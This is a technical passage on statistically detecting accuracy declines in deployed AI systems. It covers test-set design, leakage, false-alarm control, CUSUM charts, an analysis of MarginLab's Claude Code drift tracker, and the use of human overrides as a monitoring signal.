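### Why some easy cases should stay

The questions that never flipped in the ten runs still accounted for 202 of the 1,864 flips caused by the first compressed version and 356 of the 2,472 caused by the second. A case that doesn't flip under a little added randomness may therefore still flip after a real change to the system.

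Some faults affect only easy cases. In the earlier example of a system with varying outputs, the update broke 3% of all cases, all from the 85% that the system had always got right. A set of only borderline cases would contain none of the broken ones, so its average score would not change. Adding 84 randomly chosen easy cases would give a 95% chance of including at least one broken case.

Which cases are borderline also depends on the version the owner used to find them. A new model may reliably get some of them right and make errors on cases that used to be stable, so the owner should repeat the screening after a major replacement.

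The owner also needs easy cases to estimate live accuracy. An owner who keeps every borderline case and a random tenth of the stable ones can estimate it by counting each stable case ten times. Without stable cases, the owner can still use the set to tell whether one version is worse than another, but not to estimate how many errors to expect in a month's work.

### Wrong reference answers

Experts make mistakes, and a case with the wrong reference answer counts against the system when it is right. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a share e of the reference answers is wrong, regardless of whether the system gets the case right. A system with true accuracy p will then score

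p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, the drop from 90% to 87% appears as a drop from 86% to 83.3%. Because the measured drop is 2.7 points instead of 3 and the scores vary more, detecting it takes 1,074 fresh cases instead of 670. It takes 817 if 2% of the key is wrong and 1,638 if 10% is.

The quickest way to find wrong reference answers is to recheck the cases that the system appears to get wrong. In a set of 1,000 cases with 20 wrong reference answers, a system with 90% accuracy would appear to make 116 errors. About 18 of these would be correct outputs marked against a wrong reference answer. The owner would therefore find nearly all 20 by reviewing those 116 cases. Checking a random sample of the apparent successes shows whether many wrong reference answers remain among them.

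The source of the answers affects how much checking they need. Sanayei and colleagues note that taking answers from old radiology reports is cheaper than re-examining images but less reliable, because reports often leave out findings the radiologist considered irrelevant. For the PERFORMS cases, an experienced radiologist rechecked the marked position of all 328 cancers against the biopsy records in 2023.

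When a reference answer changes, the owner has to rescore the earlier runs too, or the correction will look like a flip. Rescoring is possible only if the owner has stored the system's outputs as well as whether each was right.

### Cases that leak into training

A test case loses its value if the system has learned its answer. A vendor may train on cases that a customer sent with a fault report, or an engineer may copy test cases into a prompt as examples. These cases make the score too high and can hide a decline completely. If the system has learned 23% of the set and gets all of those cases right, it will score 90% even if its accuracy on the other cases has fallen to 87%.

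Engineers can also fit a system to the test set without showing it the answers. Suppose they try ten prompts on 300 cases and keep the one with the best score. If the prompts are equally accurate, and for any two of them one is right and the other wrong on 10% of cases, the best score will be about two percentage points too high on average. The chosen prompt will probably score lower on new cases, even though the system hasn't become less accurate. Engineers therefore need a separate set of cases for development.

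The developers of the Lunit system had no access to the 600 PERFORMS cases before or after the study, according to Taib and colleagues. An owner who sends cases to an outside provider can ask for similar restrictions in the contract, and should keep the reference answers out of every request. Comparing the system's accuracy on the stored cases with its accuracy on fresh cases of the same kind can reveal leakage. If the system scores 95% on the stored cases and 88% on 300 new ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It could come from leakage, tuning to the set or a change in the work.

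### Replacing cases without losing the baseline

Even a sealed set goes out of date. An insurer may change its rules, making a previously correct decision wrong. A form may go out of use, or new scanner software may change the images. If only the mix of cases has changed, the owner can update the weights for each group without replacing any cases, but reweighting can't make up for a type of case that the set doesn't contain.

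When cases do need replacing, the owner has to separate the effect of the new cases from any change in the system. The owner does this with an overlap period, running the same version of the system on both the old and new cases.

Suppose the example system scores 900 on a set of 1,000, and the owner wants to replace 250 cases. The current version gets 225 of the outgoing cases right and 215 of the incoming ones. Its baseline on the revised set is therefore

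900 − 225 + 215 = 890

If the next version scores 880, it has lost one percentage point. Without the overlap, the owner would compare 880 with 900 and see a drop of two percentage points, half of it due to the new cases. If outputs vary, the owner should average several runs during the overlap, so that one unusual result does not become the new baseline.

The owner should finish replacing cases before an update arrives. The provider may withdraw the old version as soon as it releases a new one, and the owner then cannot test the old version on the new cases.

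A case should go if its form is obsolete or its answer is outdated. If the system still receives that kind of work, though, repeated failure is not a reason to remove a case, because removing failures raises the score without improving the system.

If the owner replaces 250 cases every year, none of the original 1,000 will be left after four years. The owner can still add up the changes measured each year, but the total over four equally precise comparisons has twice the standard deviation of a single comparison. A permanent core avoids this for as long as its cases and answers remain valid, because the owner can compare the current version directly with the one accepted years earlier. With 500 core cases and a flip rate of 10%, the owner can detect a drop of about 3.5 points.

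## Repeated runs and when to raise an alarm

A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for one check after an update, but an owner who checks every week runs that risk 52 times a year. If the checks are independent and accuracy never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

With weekly checks, the owner would investigate an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. With monthly checks, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Daily checks would produce about 18 a year.

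The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole year by the number of checks. With 52 checks, each gets a rate of about 0.1%, which keeps the yearly rate at or below 5% even if the checks are not independent. But with this stricter alarm, detecting the slide from 90% to 87% with 80% power would take about 1,640 fresh cases in each check instead of 670. For the example system, that is about 70% of a week's work.

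### Why reruns of the same cases are not independent

The 93% figure does not apply to a fixed test set. Suppose a contract requires 90% accuracy, and the owner reruns the same cases every week on a deterministic system that nobody changes. The set has a 5% chance of containing enough difficult cases to trigger the alarm. Every run gives the same result, so either all 52 runs give a false alarm or none do, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the year stays at 5%. The later runs also add no evidence about accuracy on other cases.

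If the owner compares each run with the system's earlier results on the same cases, an unchanged deterministic system gives no false alarms, because its results on those cases change only when the system does. With four updates a year, the owner has four chances of a false alarm, however often the set runs between updates. If outputs vary from run to run, each rerun adds some new random variation, but the choice of cases still affects every run in the same way.

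For the same reason, the owner should not feed reruns into a running total as if they were new cases.

Even checks on fresh cases are not fully independent if they share a baseline. Suppose the owner compares a new sample each week with one acceptance sample of the same size, using a test that allows for the uncertainty in both. If each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is about 47%, compared with 93% if the checks were independent. The average number of false alarms is 2.6 in either case, but with a shared baseline they come in clusters. If the acceptance score was too high by luck, the owner may get repeated false alarms, so a second alarm is weaker confirmation of a decline than it appears.

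### A frozen baseline can reveal a gradual slide

Suppose the example system gets a small update every month, and each update lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. After six months, accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. The owner runs the same 1,000 cases after each update and applies the exact test for flips. The table shows one possible set of results.

| Month | Score | Losses and gains since last month | p-value | Losses and gains since acceptance | p-value |
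|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 895 | 27 and 22 | 28% | 27 and 22 | 28% |
| 2 | 890 | 27 and 22 | 28% | 38 and 28 | 13% |
| 3 | 885 | 27 and 22 | 28% | 47 and 32 | 6% |
| 4 | 880 | 27 and 22 | 28% | 55 and 35 | 2% |
| 5 | 875 | 27 and 22 | 28% | 60 and 35 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 870 | 27 and 22 | 28% | 65 and 35 | 0.2% |

An owner who compares each run only with the previous one sees a loss of five cases every month and never gets an alarm. Comparing each run with the acceptance run raises an alarm in month four, when the decline reaches the 5% limit. If the owner divides the 5% among the six checks, each check has a limit of 0.8%, and the alarm comes in month five.

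Once a comparison with the frozen baseline shows a decline, comparing each monthly run with the previous one is still useful for finding the cause, because it shows which cases each update broke. The owner therefore needs to keep the acceptance results as well as the latest ones.

In *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression*, the software company Basedash says it keeps a fixed baseline for each model. Its testing tool reports a decline only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference from that baseline is below zero. The tool also prints the smallest effect that the test can currently detect, so engineers can tell whether they need more trials.

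A separate baseline for each model makes it easier to test changes to the rest of the system, such as the prompt. But if the owner replaces the model several times and starts from a new baseline each time, small losses in accuracy from one model to the next can go unnoticed. The owner can avoid this by also comparing each new model with the original acceptance results.

### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

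Separate checks waste information, because a sample that falls just short of the alarm threshold is some evidence of a decline but doesn't count towards the next check. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence across checks. It works best when there is a steady supply of fresh cases with known answers.

For each case, the owner compares how probable the result would be under two error rates, 10% before the slide and 13% after it. An error is 0.13 ÷ 0.10 = 1.3 times as likely after the slide. A correct answer is 0.87 ÷ 0.90 = 0.967 times as likely. The chart adds the natural logarithms of these ratios:

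- An error adds ln(1.3), or 0.262.
- A correct answer adds ln(0.87 ÷ 0.90), or −0.034.

If the total falls below zero, the owner resets it to zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score for this case)

Here is a short sequence:

| Case | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 (reset from −0.034) |
| 2 | Error | 0.262 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.228 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.195 |
| 5 | Error | 0.457 |
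| 6 | Error | 0.719 |
| 7 | Correct | 0.685 |

About eight correct answers cancel out one error. If no more errors followed, the total would be back at zero after another 21 cases. Without the reset, a long period of good results would push the total far below zero, and a later decline would take a long time to bring it back up.

The owner raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, here 4. At 90% accuracy, the score for a case averages −0.0043, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 87%, it averages

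0.13 × 0.262 − 0.87 × 0.034 = 0.0046

Dividing 4 by 0.0046 gives roughly 870 cases from the start of the decline to the alarm. This estimate is somewhat high because the resets at zero cancel some of the downward steps. A closer approximation gives an average of about 680 cases, though individual delays vary widely.

### Setting the threshold

A CUSUM has no fixed false-alarm rate per check. Even if accuracy never changes, the total will eventually reach any threshold, so the owner chooses how many cases should pass between false alarms on average. No simple formula gives that interval exactly, so the owner has to simulate it:

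1. Generate a long series of random cases with a 10% error rate.
2. Run the chart until the total reaches the threshold, and record the number of cases.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the average.
4. Raise the threshold if the average is too short.

Running the same simulation with 13% errors gives the delay in detecting the slide. The following approximations can serve as starting points:

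| Threshold | Average cases between false alarms | Average cases to detect the slide to 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,300 | 470 |
| 4 | 13,000 | 680 |
| 5 | 37,000 | 890 |

Raising the threshold by 1 roughly triples the interval between false alarms and delays detection by about 210 cases. If the owner of the example system gets expert answers for 1,000 new cases a month, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once every 13 months and detects the decline after about three weeks. With 100 cases a month, detection takes nearly seven months.

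The intervals between false alarms depend heavily on the baseline. If accuracy was 89% all along and the acceptance test overestimated it by one percentage point, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 3,100 cases instead of every 13,000. The chart works best for declines close to the one the owner designed it for. The total tends to rise only when the error rate is above 11.4%, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% could go unnoticed for a long time.

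### CUSUM or fixed windows

The owner could instead divide the same stream of cases into separate windows of 670 and test each one at a 5% false-alarm rate. That gives a false alarm about every 13,400 cases, close to the interval for a CUSUM with a threshold of 4. The two methods differ in how quickly they detect a decline that begins at a random moment:

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Average delay, CUSUM | Average delay, windows of 670 |
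|---|---|---|
| 87% | 680 cases | 850 cases |
| 80% | 155 cases | 460 cases |
| 50% | 36 cases | 370 cases |

The CUSUM detects the slide about 20% faster. It detects larger falls much faster, because the owner doesn't have to wait for the end of a window. It still needs at least 16 errors to reach the threshold from zero, so a small check aimed at sudden failures remains useful.

Fixed windows are easier to explain and directly estimate current accuracy, which a CUSUM total does not. After an alarm, though, the last time the CUSUM total was zero gives a rough estimate of when the decline began. The owner can compare this date with the record of updates.

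### Tests that stay valid at every look

An owner may also want to check the results after every case and stop as soon as they are clear. An ordinary significance test is not valid when used this way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that if someone checks the p-value continuously, it will eventually fall below the chosen limit even when nothing has changed.

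Their alternative uses the same ratios as the CUSUM, but multiplies them together without resets. The product starts at 1, and the owner raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however often the owner looks. For a false-alarm rate of α, the limit is 1 ÷ α. Equivalently, the owner can add up the scores for each case, which are the logarithms of the ratios, and raise an alarm when the total reaches ln(20), or about 3.

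If the system's accuracy has already fallen to 87% when the test begins, the alarm comes after about 670 cases on average. The fixed test happens to be the same size, but here the owner can stop earlier when the evidence is clear. For a fall to 50%, a version of the test designed for that accuracy takes about seven cases on average.

Zhou and colleagues developed their method for testers who choose each case based on earlier results, often with only 10 to 50 cases. These testers look for a group of cases on which the system falls below a minimum standard. In their experiments, the tests sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 cases. Because the testers seek out difficult cases, the results do not measure average accuracy.

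Another approach is to use *confidence sequences*, which are confidence intervals that the owner can update after each case without raising the overall error rate. *Testing SLO-type properties with the confidence sequence method* (2018) applies one to software that has to meet a standard a certain percentage of the time. The method determines when there are enough observations for a verdict and limits the probability that the verdict is wrong. It would suit an owner who wants to know whether a new system meets a required accuracy.

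Both methods are less suited to detecting a decline that begins after a long period of good performance. After 5,000 cases at 90% accuracy, the total without resets would be about −21. If accuracy then fell to 87%, the total would take another 5,300 cases on average to reach 3. A CUSUM avoids this delay but no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Zhou and colleagues also describe versions of their test that allow for a change partway through.

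### MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code

A daily test of Claude Code by the company MarginLab illustrates several of these problems. MarginLab built the test in response to Anthropic's September 2025 report on faults that had made its models worse. Each day, the test runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and records how many it completes correctly. At the end of January 2026, MarginLab reported a pass rate of 54% over 655 evaluations in the previous 30 days, compared with a baseline of 58%, and described the decline as statistically significant.

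A single day's test on 50 tasks would usually miss a four-point decline. If the pass rate fell from 58% to 54%, a two-sided test at the 5% level would flag the fall on only about one day in ten. If the pass rate didn't change, running the same test daily for 30 days would have about a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm, assuming the days were independent. Some of those false alarms would be for apparent improvements.

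Combining the days helps, but 655 evaluations amount to only about 13 full days of testing. Whether the four-point fall is significant depends on how precisely MarginLab knew the baseline. The table treats the evaluations as independent:

| Evaluations behind the 58% baseline | Two-sided p-value for the fall to 54% |
|---|---|
| Baseline known exactly | 4% |
| 6,500 | 5% |
| 655 | 14% |
| 350 | 22% |
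| 50 | 58% |

If the baseline is exact, the threshold for significance is 3.8 points, and the reported fall only just exceeds it. Rounding in the two percentages could change whether the fall is significant. If the baseline came from another 655 evaluations, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

### Checking the tracker's thresholds

A later version of the tracker, for the model Claude Opus 4.6, had a separate threshold for each sample size. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the changes needed for significance at the 5% level as 13.8 points for 50 evaluations, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. These correspond to one day, one week and four weeks of testing. The article says that MarginLab models each result as a *Bernoulli trial*, an independent event with two possible outcomes. For a pass rate p and n evaluations, the usual margin would be

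1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

| Evaluations | Reported threshold | Margin at a 55% pass rate | Pass rate that would give the reported threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8 points | 13.8 points | about 55% |
| 350 | 4.8 points | 5.2 points | about 70% |
| 1,400 | 2.3 points | 2.6 points | about 74% |

The first threshold matches the formula, but no single pass rate gives all three thresholds. Pass rates below 50% don't help, because the formula gives the same margin at 30% as at 70%. The article gives no formula for the smaller thresholds, so MarginLab may have used another method for longer periods.

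The thresholds suggest that MarginLab treated the baseline as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the baseline would have made them larger, especially for the longer periods, because running more new evaluations doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Instead, the reported thresholds shrink slightly faster over longer periods than the simple formula predicts. With a pass rate of 55% and a baseline from 1,400 evaluations, allowing for this uncertainty would raise the four-week threshold from 2.3 points to about 3.7.

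### What changes when tasks repeat

The 1,400 evaluations over four weeks must include repeated tasks, because the public set has only 731, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab uses only part of that set, which it describes as a "curated, contamination-resistant subset" (quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*), meaning tasks that the model is less likely to have seen in training. The descriptions suggest that the same 50 tasks run every day, which would mean about 13 runs of each in the January figures.

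When an evaluation repeats the same tasks, the simple margin can be too wide for performance on those tasks and too narrow for performance on all similar tasks. Suppose that Claude Code always solves 24 of the 50 tasks, never solves 16 and solves the other ten half the time. Its pass rate is 58%. Over 655 evaluations of these tasks, random variation in its answers gives the pass rate a standard deviation of 0.9 points, while the simple formula gives 1.9 points. As an estimate of performance on all similar tasks, the pass rate has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, because it depends on only 50 tasks.

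The January decline could therefore be stronger evidence than the simple calculation suggests, if MarginLab measured the baseline on the same tasks and asked only whether performance on them had changed. To find out, it would need to compare each task's pass rate before and after the decline. A decline across many tasks would also be better evidence of a general decline than one in two or three. Results from the same day may not be independent, because a server problem can affect all 50 tasks at once.

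The same issue affects leaderboards. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* examined a leaderboard on which every AI agent attempts each of 89 tasks at least five times. After grouping the attempts by task, it found that 24 of 25 differences between neighbouring agents were small enough to be noise.

### The January fault and the 30-day decline

At about the same time, Anthropic separately confirmed a fault in Claude Code's *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. A member of the Claude Code team said that the fault began on 26 January and that the company reversed the change that caused it on 28 January.

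The fault alone does not explain the decline over 30 days. If it affected all three days in full, it touched at most 150 of the 655 evaluations. To lower the overall pass rate from 58% to 54%, it would have had to cut the rate on those days by about 17 points, to around 41%. It may have contributed, but Anthropic's confirmation of the fault is not evidence that performance had been falling all month. A significant result over 30 days also does not show when a decline began.

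The tracker also tests the model and the harness together. MarginLab says it always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so the results reflect what users get. But a change in the results could come from the model, the harness or the servers. According to Simon Willison's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on quality complaints, three faults in the harness, not the models, caused the problems.

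The computer that runs the tasks can also change the score. Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise* tested the same Claude model and harness on the same tasks under six different limits on computing resources. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of attempts to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. A daily test therefore needs fixed resource limits and a separate record of infrastructure errors. After an alarm, rerunning the tasks with the old harness can help identify the cause if the old model is still available.

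### A CUSUM in two hospital trusts

Hospitals often can't get expert answers for new cases quickly, so some monitoring systems apply a CUSUM to the AI system's outputs instead of its errors. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested this approach with two commercial tools that report findings on chest X-rays. They ran the tools on stored images from two National Health Service trusts to simulate live use. The company Newton's Tree owns the monitoring platform and employs some of the researchers.

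The chart tracked how often each tool reported each finding. Since some findings are more common in older patients, the researchers first used age and sex to estimate the probability of a positive output for each image. The chart then compared two possibilities: that the odds of a positive output were as expected, or that they had doubled. If p is the expected probability, the scores are

- positive output: ln(2 ÷ (1 + p))
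- negative output: −ln(1 + p)

At an expected probability of 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. At 40%, a positive output adds only 0.36, because it is less surprising. A second chart tested for a halving of the odds.

For each chart, Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 series in which nothing had changed, and chose a threshold that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them. That rate applies to the whole study period, so a hospital that monitored for longer with the same threshold would have a higher chance of a false alarm.

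The results come from 898 images at one trust. The charts signalled that the first tool reported one finding more often and two others less often, and that the second reported a mass in the centre of the chest more often. The other findings remained stable. Neither vendor updated its model during the study, so new versions cannot explain the signals.

Some or all of the four signals could be false alarms. The researchers did not adjust the thresholds for the number of charts, and 80 charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce four false alarms on average. A change in the patients could also explain the signals, because the calculation adjusted only for age and sex. The team could not repeat the analysis at the second trust because the platform had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days.

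### What output rates cannot show

None of these signals shows that either tool became less accurate, because the study did not establish the correct answers. The share of cases that a system flags depends on prevalence, π, as well as on its sensitivity and specificity:

share flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a system examines 1,000 images, of which 100 show a disease. It correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 90 of the others, so it flags 180 images and has 90% accuracy. Later it flags only 75 of the 100 diseased cases, along with 105 of the others. It still flags 180, so a CUSUM on the output rate would not detect the decline, even though accuracy has fallen to 87% and missed cases have risen from 10 to 25.

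The share of images the system flags can also change while its accuracy stays the same. If prevalence rises from 10% to 15% and the system remains 90% accurate on both positive and negative cases, it will flag 220 of every 1,000 images instead of 180.

An unexpected output rate can still reveal a real problem. When researchers ran Google's mammography system on incoming cases, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed the high rates after about two weeks and raised the system's threshold, which reduced the rates to 6.7% and 10%.

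The system's ability to rank cases had barely changed, but the old threshold flagged too many healthy women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a 98% probability that the system gave a randomly chosen breast with cancer a higher score than one without, the same as on the stored images. The researchers could not have distinguished the threshold problem from a loss of ability to recognise cancer using the output rates alone. They also needed to know which women had cancer, and there were only 73 screen-detected cancers among the 9,266 cases.

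Output rates are still worth tracking because doing so takes no expert time and covers every live case. In the example system, an owner could monitor all 10,000 outputs a month and send a fresh sample to experts whenever the rate changes unexpectedly. The owner would still need regular tests with known answers, since accuracy can fall while the rate stays the same.

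## Why reviewing every overridden case can be more sensitive

People who use an AI system see all of its live cases and tend to override the outputs that look wrong. The overridden cases therefore contain a much higher share of the system's errors than a random sample would. Brady and colleagues note that with almost all approved radiology tools, the user typically spots a failure on a particular patient before finalising the report. By reviewing every override, experts can track the error rate across all live cases while examining only a small fraction of them.

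Suppose people override 60% of the example system's errors and mistakenly override 2% of its correct outputs. An override is a *confirmed error* if the experts find that the system was wrong.

| Cases per month | At 90% accuracy | At 87% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Errors that people override (confirmed errors) | 600 | 780 |
| Correct outputs that people override | 180 | 174 |
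| Overrides to review | 780 | 954 |

The slide adds 180 confirmed errors a month. At 90% accuracy, each live case has a 6% chance of becoming a confirmed error, so the monthly count has a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 23.7

The rise is therefore about 7.6 standard deviations, far more than chance would produce. The same calculation for two other checks gives much weaker signals:

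| Check | Errors expected at 90% | Errors expected at 87% | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of 300 cases | 30 | 39 | 1.7 |
| Random audit of 780 live cases | 78 | 101 | 2.8 |
| Review of all overrides | 600 | 780 | 7.6 |

The random audit takes as much expert time as the override review did before the decline. But only 10% of the audited cases contain an error, compared with 77% of the overridden ones.

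The owner can detect the decline in three and a half days instead of waiting a month. By the one-sample formula, detecting a rise in confirmed errors from 6% to 7.8% of live cases takes about 1,170 live cases. Experts would review about 110 overrides in that time, instead of the 670 fresh cases that a random sample needs. At ten minutes per case, the review would take about 19 hours instead of 112. Reviewing all 780 overrides in a normal month takes 130 hours.

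The owner can also run a CUSUM chart on the live cases, recording whether each one is a confirmed error. With a threshold of 5, the chart would detect the decline after about 1,550 live cases on average and give a false alarm about every six months. A two-week backlog in the experts' reviews would delay the warning by two weeks.

### How many test cases the overrides are worth

The owner can measure the strength of an override review by the size of the fresh test set needed to give an equally strong signal. Let N be the number of live cases, c the catch rate, e the baseline error rate and δ the rise in the error rate.

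A test set of n cases is expected to contain nδ extra errors, and the count has a standard deviation of √(ne(1 − e)). Its signal, in standard deviations, is

nδ ÷ √(ne(1 − e))

In the override review, each live case becomes a confirmed error with probability ce. The expected rise is Ncδ, and the signal is

Ncδ ÷ √(Nce(1 − ce))

Setting the two signals equal, squaring both sides and cancelling δ² gives

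n ÷ (e(1 − e)) = Nc ÷ (e(1 − ce))

so the equivalent test-set size is

n = Nc(1 − e) ÷ (1 − ce)

For the example system, this is 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ 0.94, or about 5,700 cases. A fresh test set of that size can detect a one-point drop in accuracy, to 89%, with 80% power. Reviewing a month of overrides gives about the same power if the alarm is set at 640 confirmed errors, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

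If people caught every error, the formula would give n = N, the same as if experts had checked every live case. The formula doesn't include the rate of mistaken overrides because the experts discard those cases, though reviewing them still takes expert time.

| Catch rate | Equivalent test set for 10,000 live cases | Live cases needed to match 300 fresh test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 3,300 |
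| 30% | 2,800 | 1,080 |
| 60% | 5,700 | 520 |
| 90% | 8,900 | 340 |

At a 60% catch rate, reviewing overrides is more sensitive than a 300-case test set once the system handles more than about 520 live cases between checks. Even a 10% catch rate gives a stronger monthly signal than 300 test cases if the system handles 10,000 cases a month.

This comparison somewhat understates the sensitivity of a fixed set. After an update, the owner can compare the old and new versions case by case, which gives a stronger signal if the flip rate is below 9%. At a flip rate of 5%, 300 stored cases are as informative as 540 fresh ones, and the break-even point rises to about 940 live cases. At 3%, the lowest rate possible for this decline, they are as informative as 900 fresh cases, and the break-even point is about 1,570. This advantage applies only to declines caused by a change in the system, whereas the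 number of confirmed errors can also rise when the incoming cases become harder.

### Evidence that people override the wrong outputs

The method depends on people overriding wrong outputs more often than correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong. The catch rate is then the hit rate, and the rate of mistaken overrides is the false alarm rate.

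Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, but some scores were wrong because a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others.

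The difference was smaller for cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They declined 43% of the cases that the fault had marked by mistake and 34% of all marked cases, so an overridden case was only about 1.3 times as likely to have been marked by mistake as a marked case in general. By comparison, an overridden case in the example system is 7.7 times as likely to contain an error as a live case in general.

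The concentration is weak partly because the county never expected workers to follow every score. They also had to consider what the caller said, recent investigations and the staff available. An owner should therefore measure how many overrides involve system errors before relying on override review. If most are matters of judgement, the experts will spend most of their time on cases where the system did nothing wrong.

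### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that people catch a constant share of errors. If they became more alert and caught 78% instead of 60%, confirmed errors would rise from 600 to 780 without any decline in accuracy. The share can also fall, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how acceptance of an AI agent's outputs changes with fatigue.

It also assumes that cases are independent, but one unusual form might cause 50 errors in the same week, or one employee might override far more than the others. The owner can check this by looking at how much the count of confirmed errors varied in past months. If its standard deviation is 48 instead of 24, the rise of 180 is 3.8 standard deviations and the equivalent test set shrinks from 5,700 cases to about 1,400, so the review is still much more sensitive than a 300-case test set.

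The third assumption is that the experts judge the overrides correctly. Occasional mistakes do little harm if their rate stays the same. If the experts missed 5% of the real errors and wrongly confirmed 10% of the mistaken overrides, the decline would still raise the count by 7.2 standard deviations. A change in their standards is more serious, because if they began to side with the employee in every case, the count would rise from 600 to 780 with no change in the system.

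Like a test score, the baseline for confirmed errors is an estimate. If it comes from one earlier month, the signal falls from 7.6 standard deviations to 5.4. A 300-case test loses the same proportion of its signal if its baseline comes from another 300 fresh cases.

### Disagreements and confirmed errors

Many organisations count disagreements without establishing who was right. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that the most common monitoring method was comparing the AI's results with the radiology reports by hand. The American College of Radiology (ACR)'s Assess-AI service automates this comparison by using a language model to extract findings from the reports. According to the ACR, participating sites receive their agreement and disagreement rates, along with national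 benchmarks.

The raw override rate combines two kinds of case. If w is the share of correct outputs that people override, then

share overridden = ce + w(1 − e)

If w is constant, the raw count of overrides is almost as sensitive as the confirmed count. In the example, overrides rise from 780 to 954, or 6.5 standard deviations. This supports the Royal College of Radiologists' advice that an audit meant only to detect change may not need experts to settle every case, as long as the method stays the same. But if people started overriding 4% of correct outputs instead of 2%, the count would rise to 960 even if accuracy stayed at 90%. The owner couldn't distinguish this from the decline in accuracy without reviewing the cases.

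The College's example of disagreement rising from 3% to 8%, which concerns pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), has the same ambiguity. With 1,000 cases in each audit and a catch rate of 60%, two very different explanations fit:

| Cases per 1,000 | First audit | Second audit if the AI got worse | Second audit if staff rejected more correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 30 | 80 | 80 |
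| AI wrong | 24 | 75 | 24 |
| AI right | 6 | 5 | 56 |
| AI accuracy | 96% | 87.5% | 96% |

Reviewing the 80 disagreements would distinguish between the two explanations in the table. The College suggests monitoring all pneumothorax detections more closely until the department understands the cause.

The share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong varies widely between studies. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a thoracic radiologist reviewed 546 scans on which the AI and the original report disagreed, and sided with the report on all but two. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at cases where at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compared an AI system with radiologists who could choose to use it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*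 compared an AI system with readers of different experience in Singapore.

| Task and readers | Disagreements | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, original reports | 546 | over 99% |
| Children's fractures, majority of seven radiologists | 86 | 88% |
| Adult and child trauma, radiologists with AI available | 144 | 47% |
| Mammography, consultants | 319 | 45% |
| Mammography, junior residents | 838 | 33% |

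The mammography results depended heavily on the readers. The junior residents had more than twice as many disagreements with the AI as the consultants did, and the AI was right in two-thirds of them. If a hospital moved work from consultants to junior residents, its disagreement rate could rise sharply without any change in the AI.

A change in policy can have a similar effect. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) studied simpler, rule-based warnings at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to override many more warnings that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. A technical team found no fault in the rules and no recent changes to them. The clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time, which was one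 factor in the increase.

### When a fixed test set is better

Override review needs live outputs, so it can't catch a bad update before release, as testing on a fixed set can. By the time the overrides show that accuracy has fallen to 87%, the example system will have made about 35 extra errors, and people will have accepted about 14 of them.

An owner can get some evidence from live cases before release by running the system in *shadow mode*, in which it processes the cases but staff do not see its outputs. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that starts this way and compares the AI's findings with the radiologists' reports. The disagreement rate from this phase is a poor baseline for the later override rate, because staff may decide differently once they can see the outputs.

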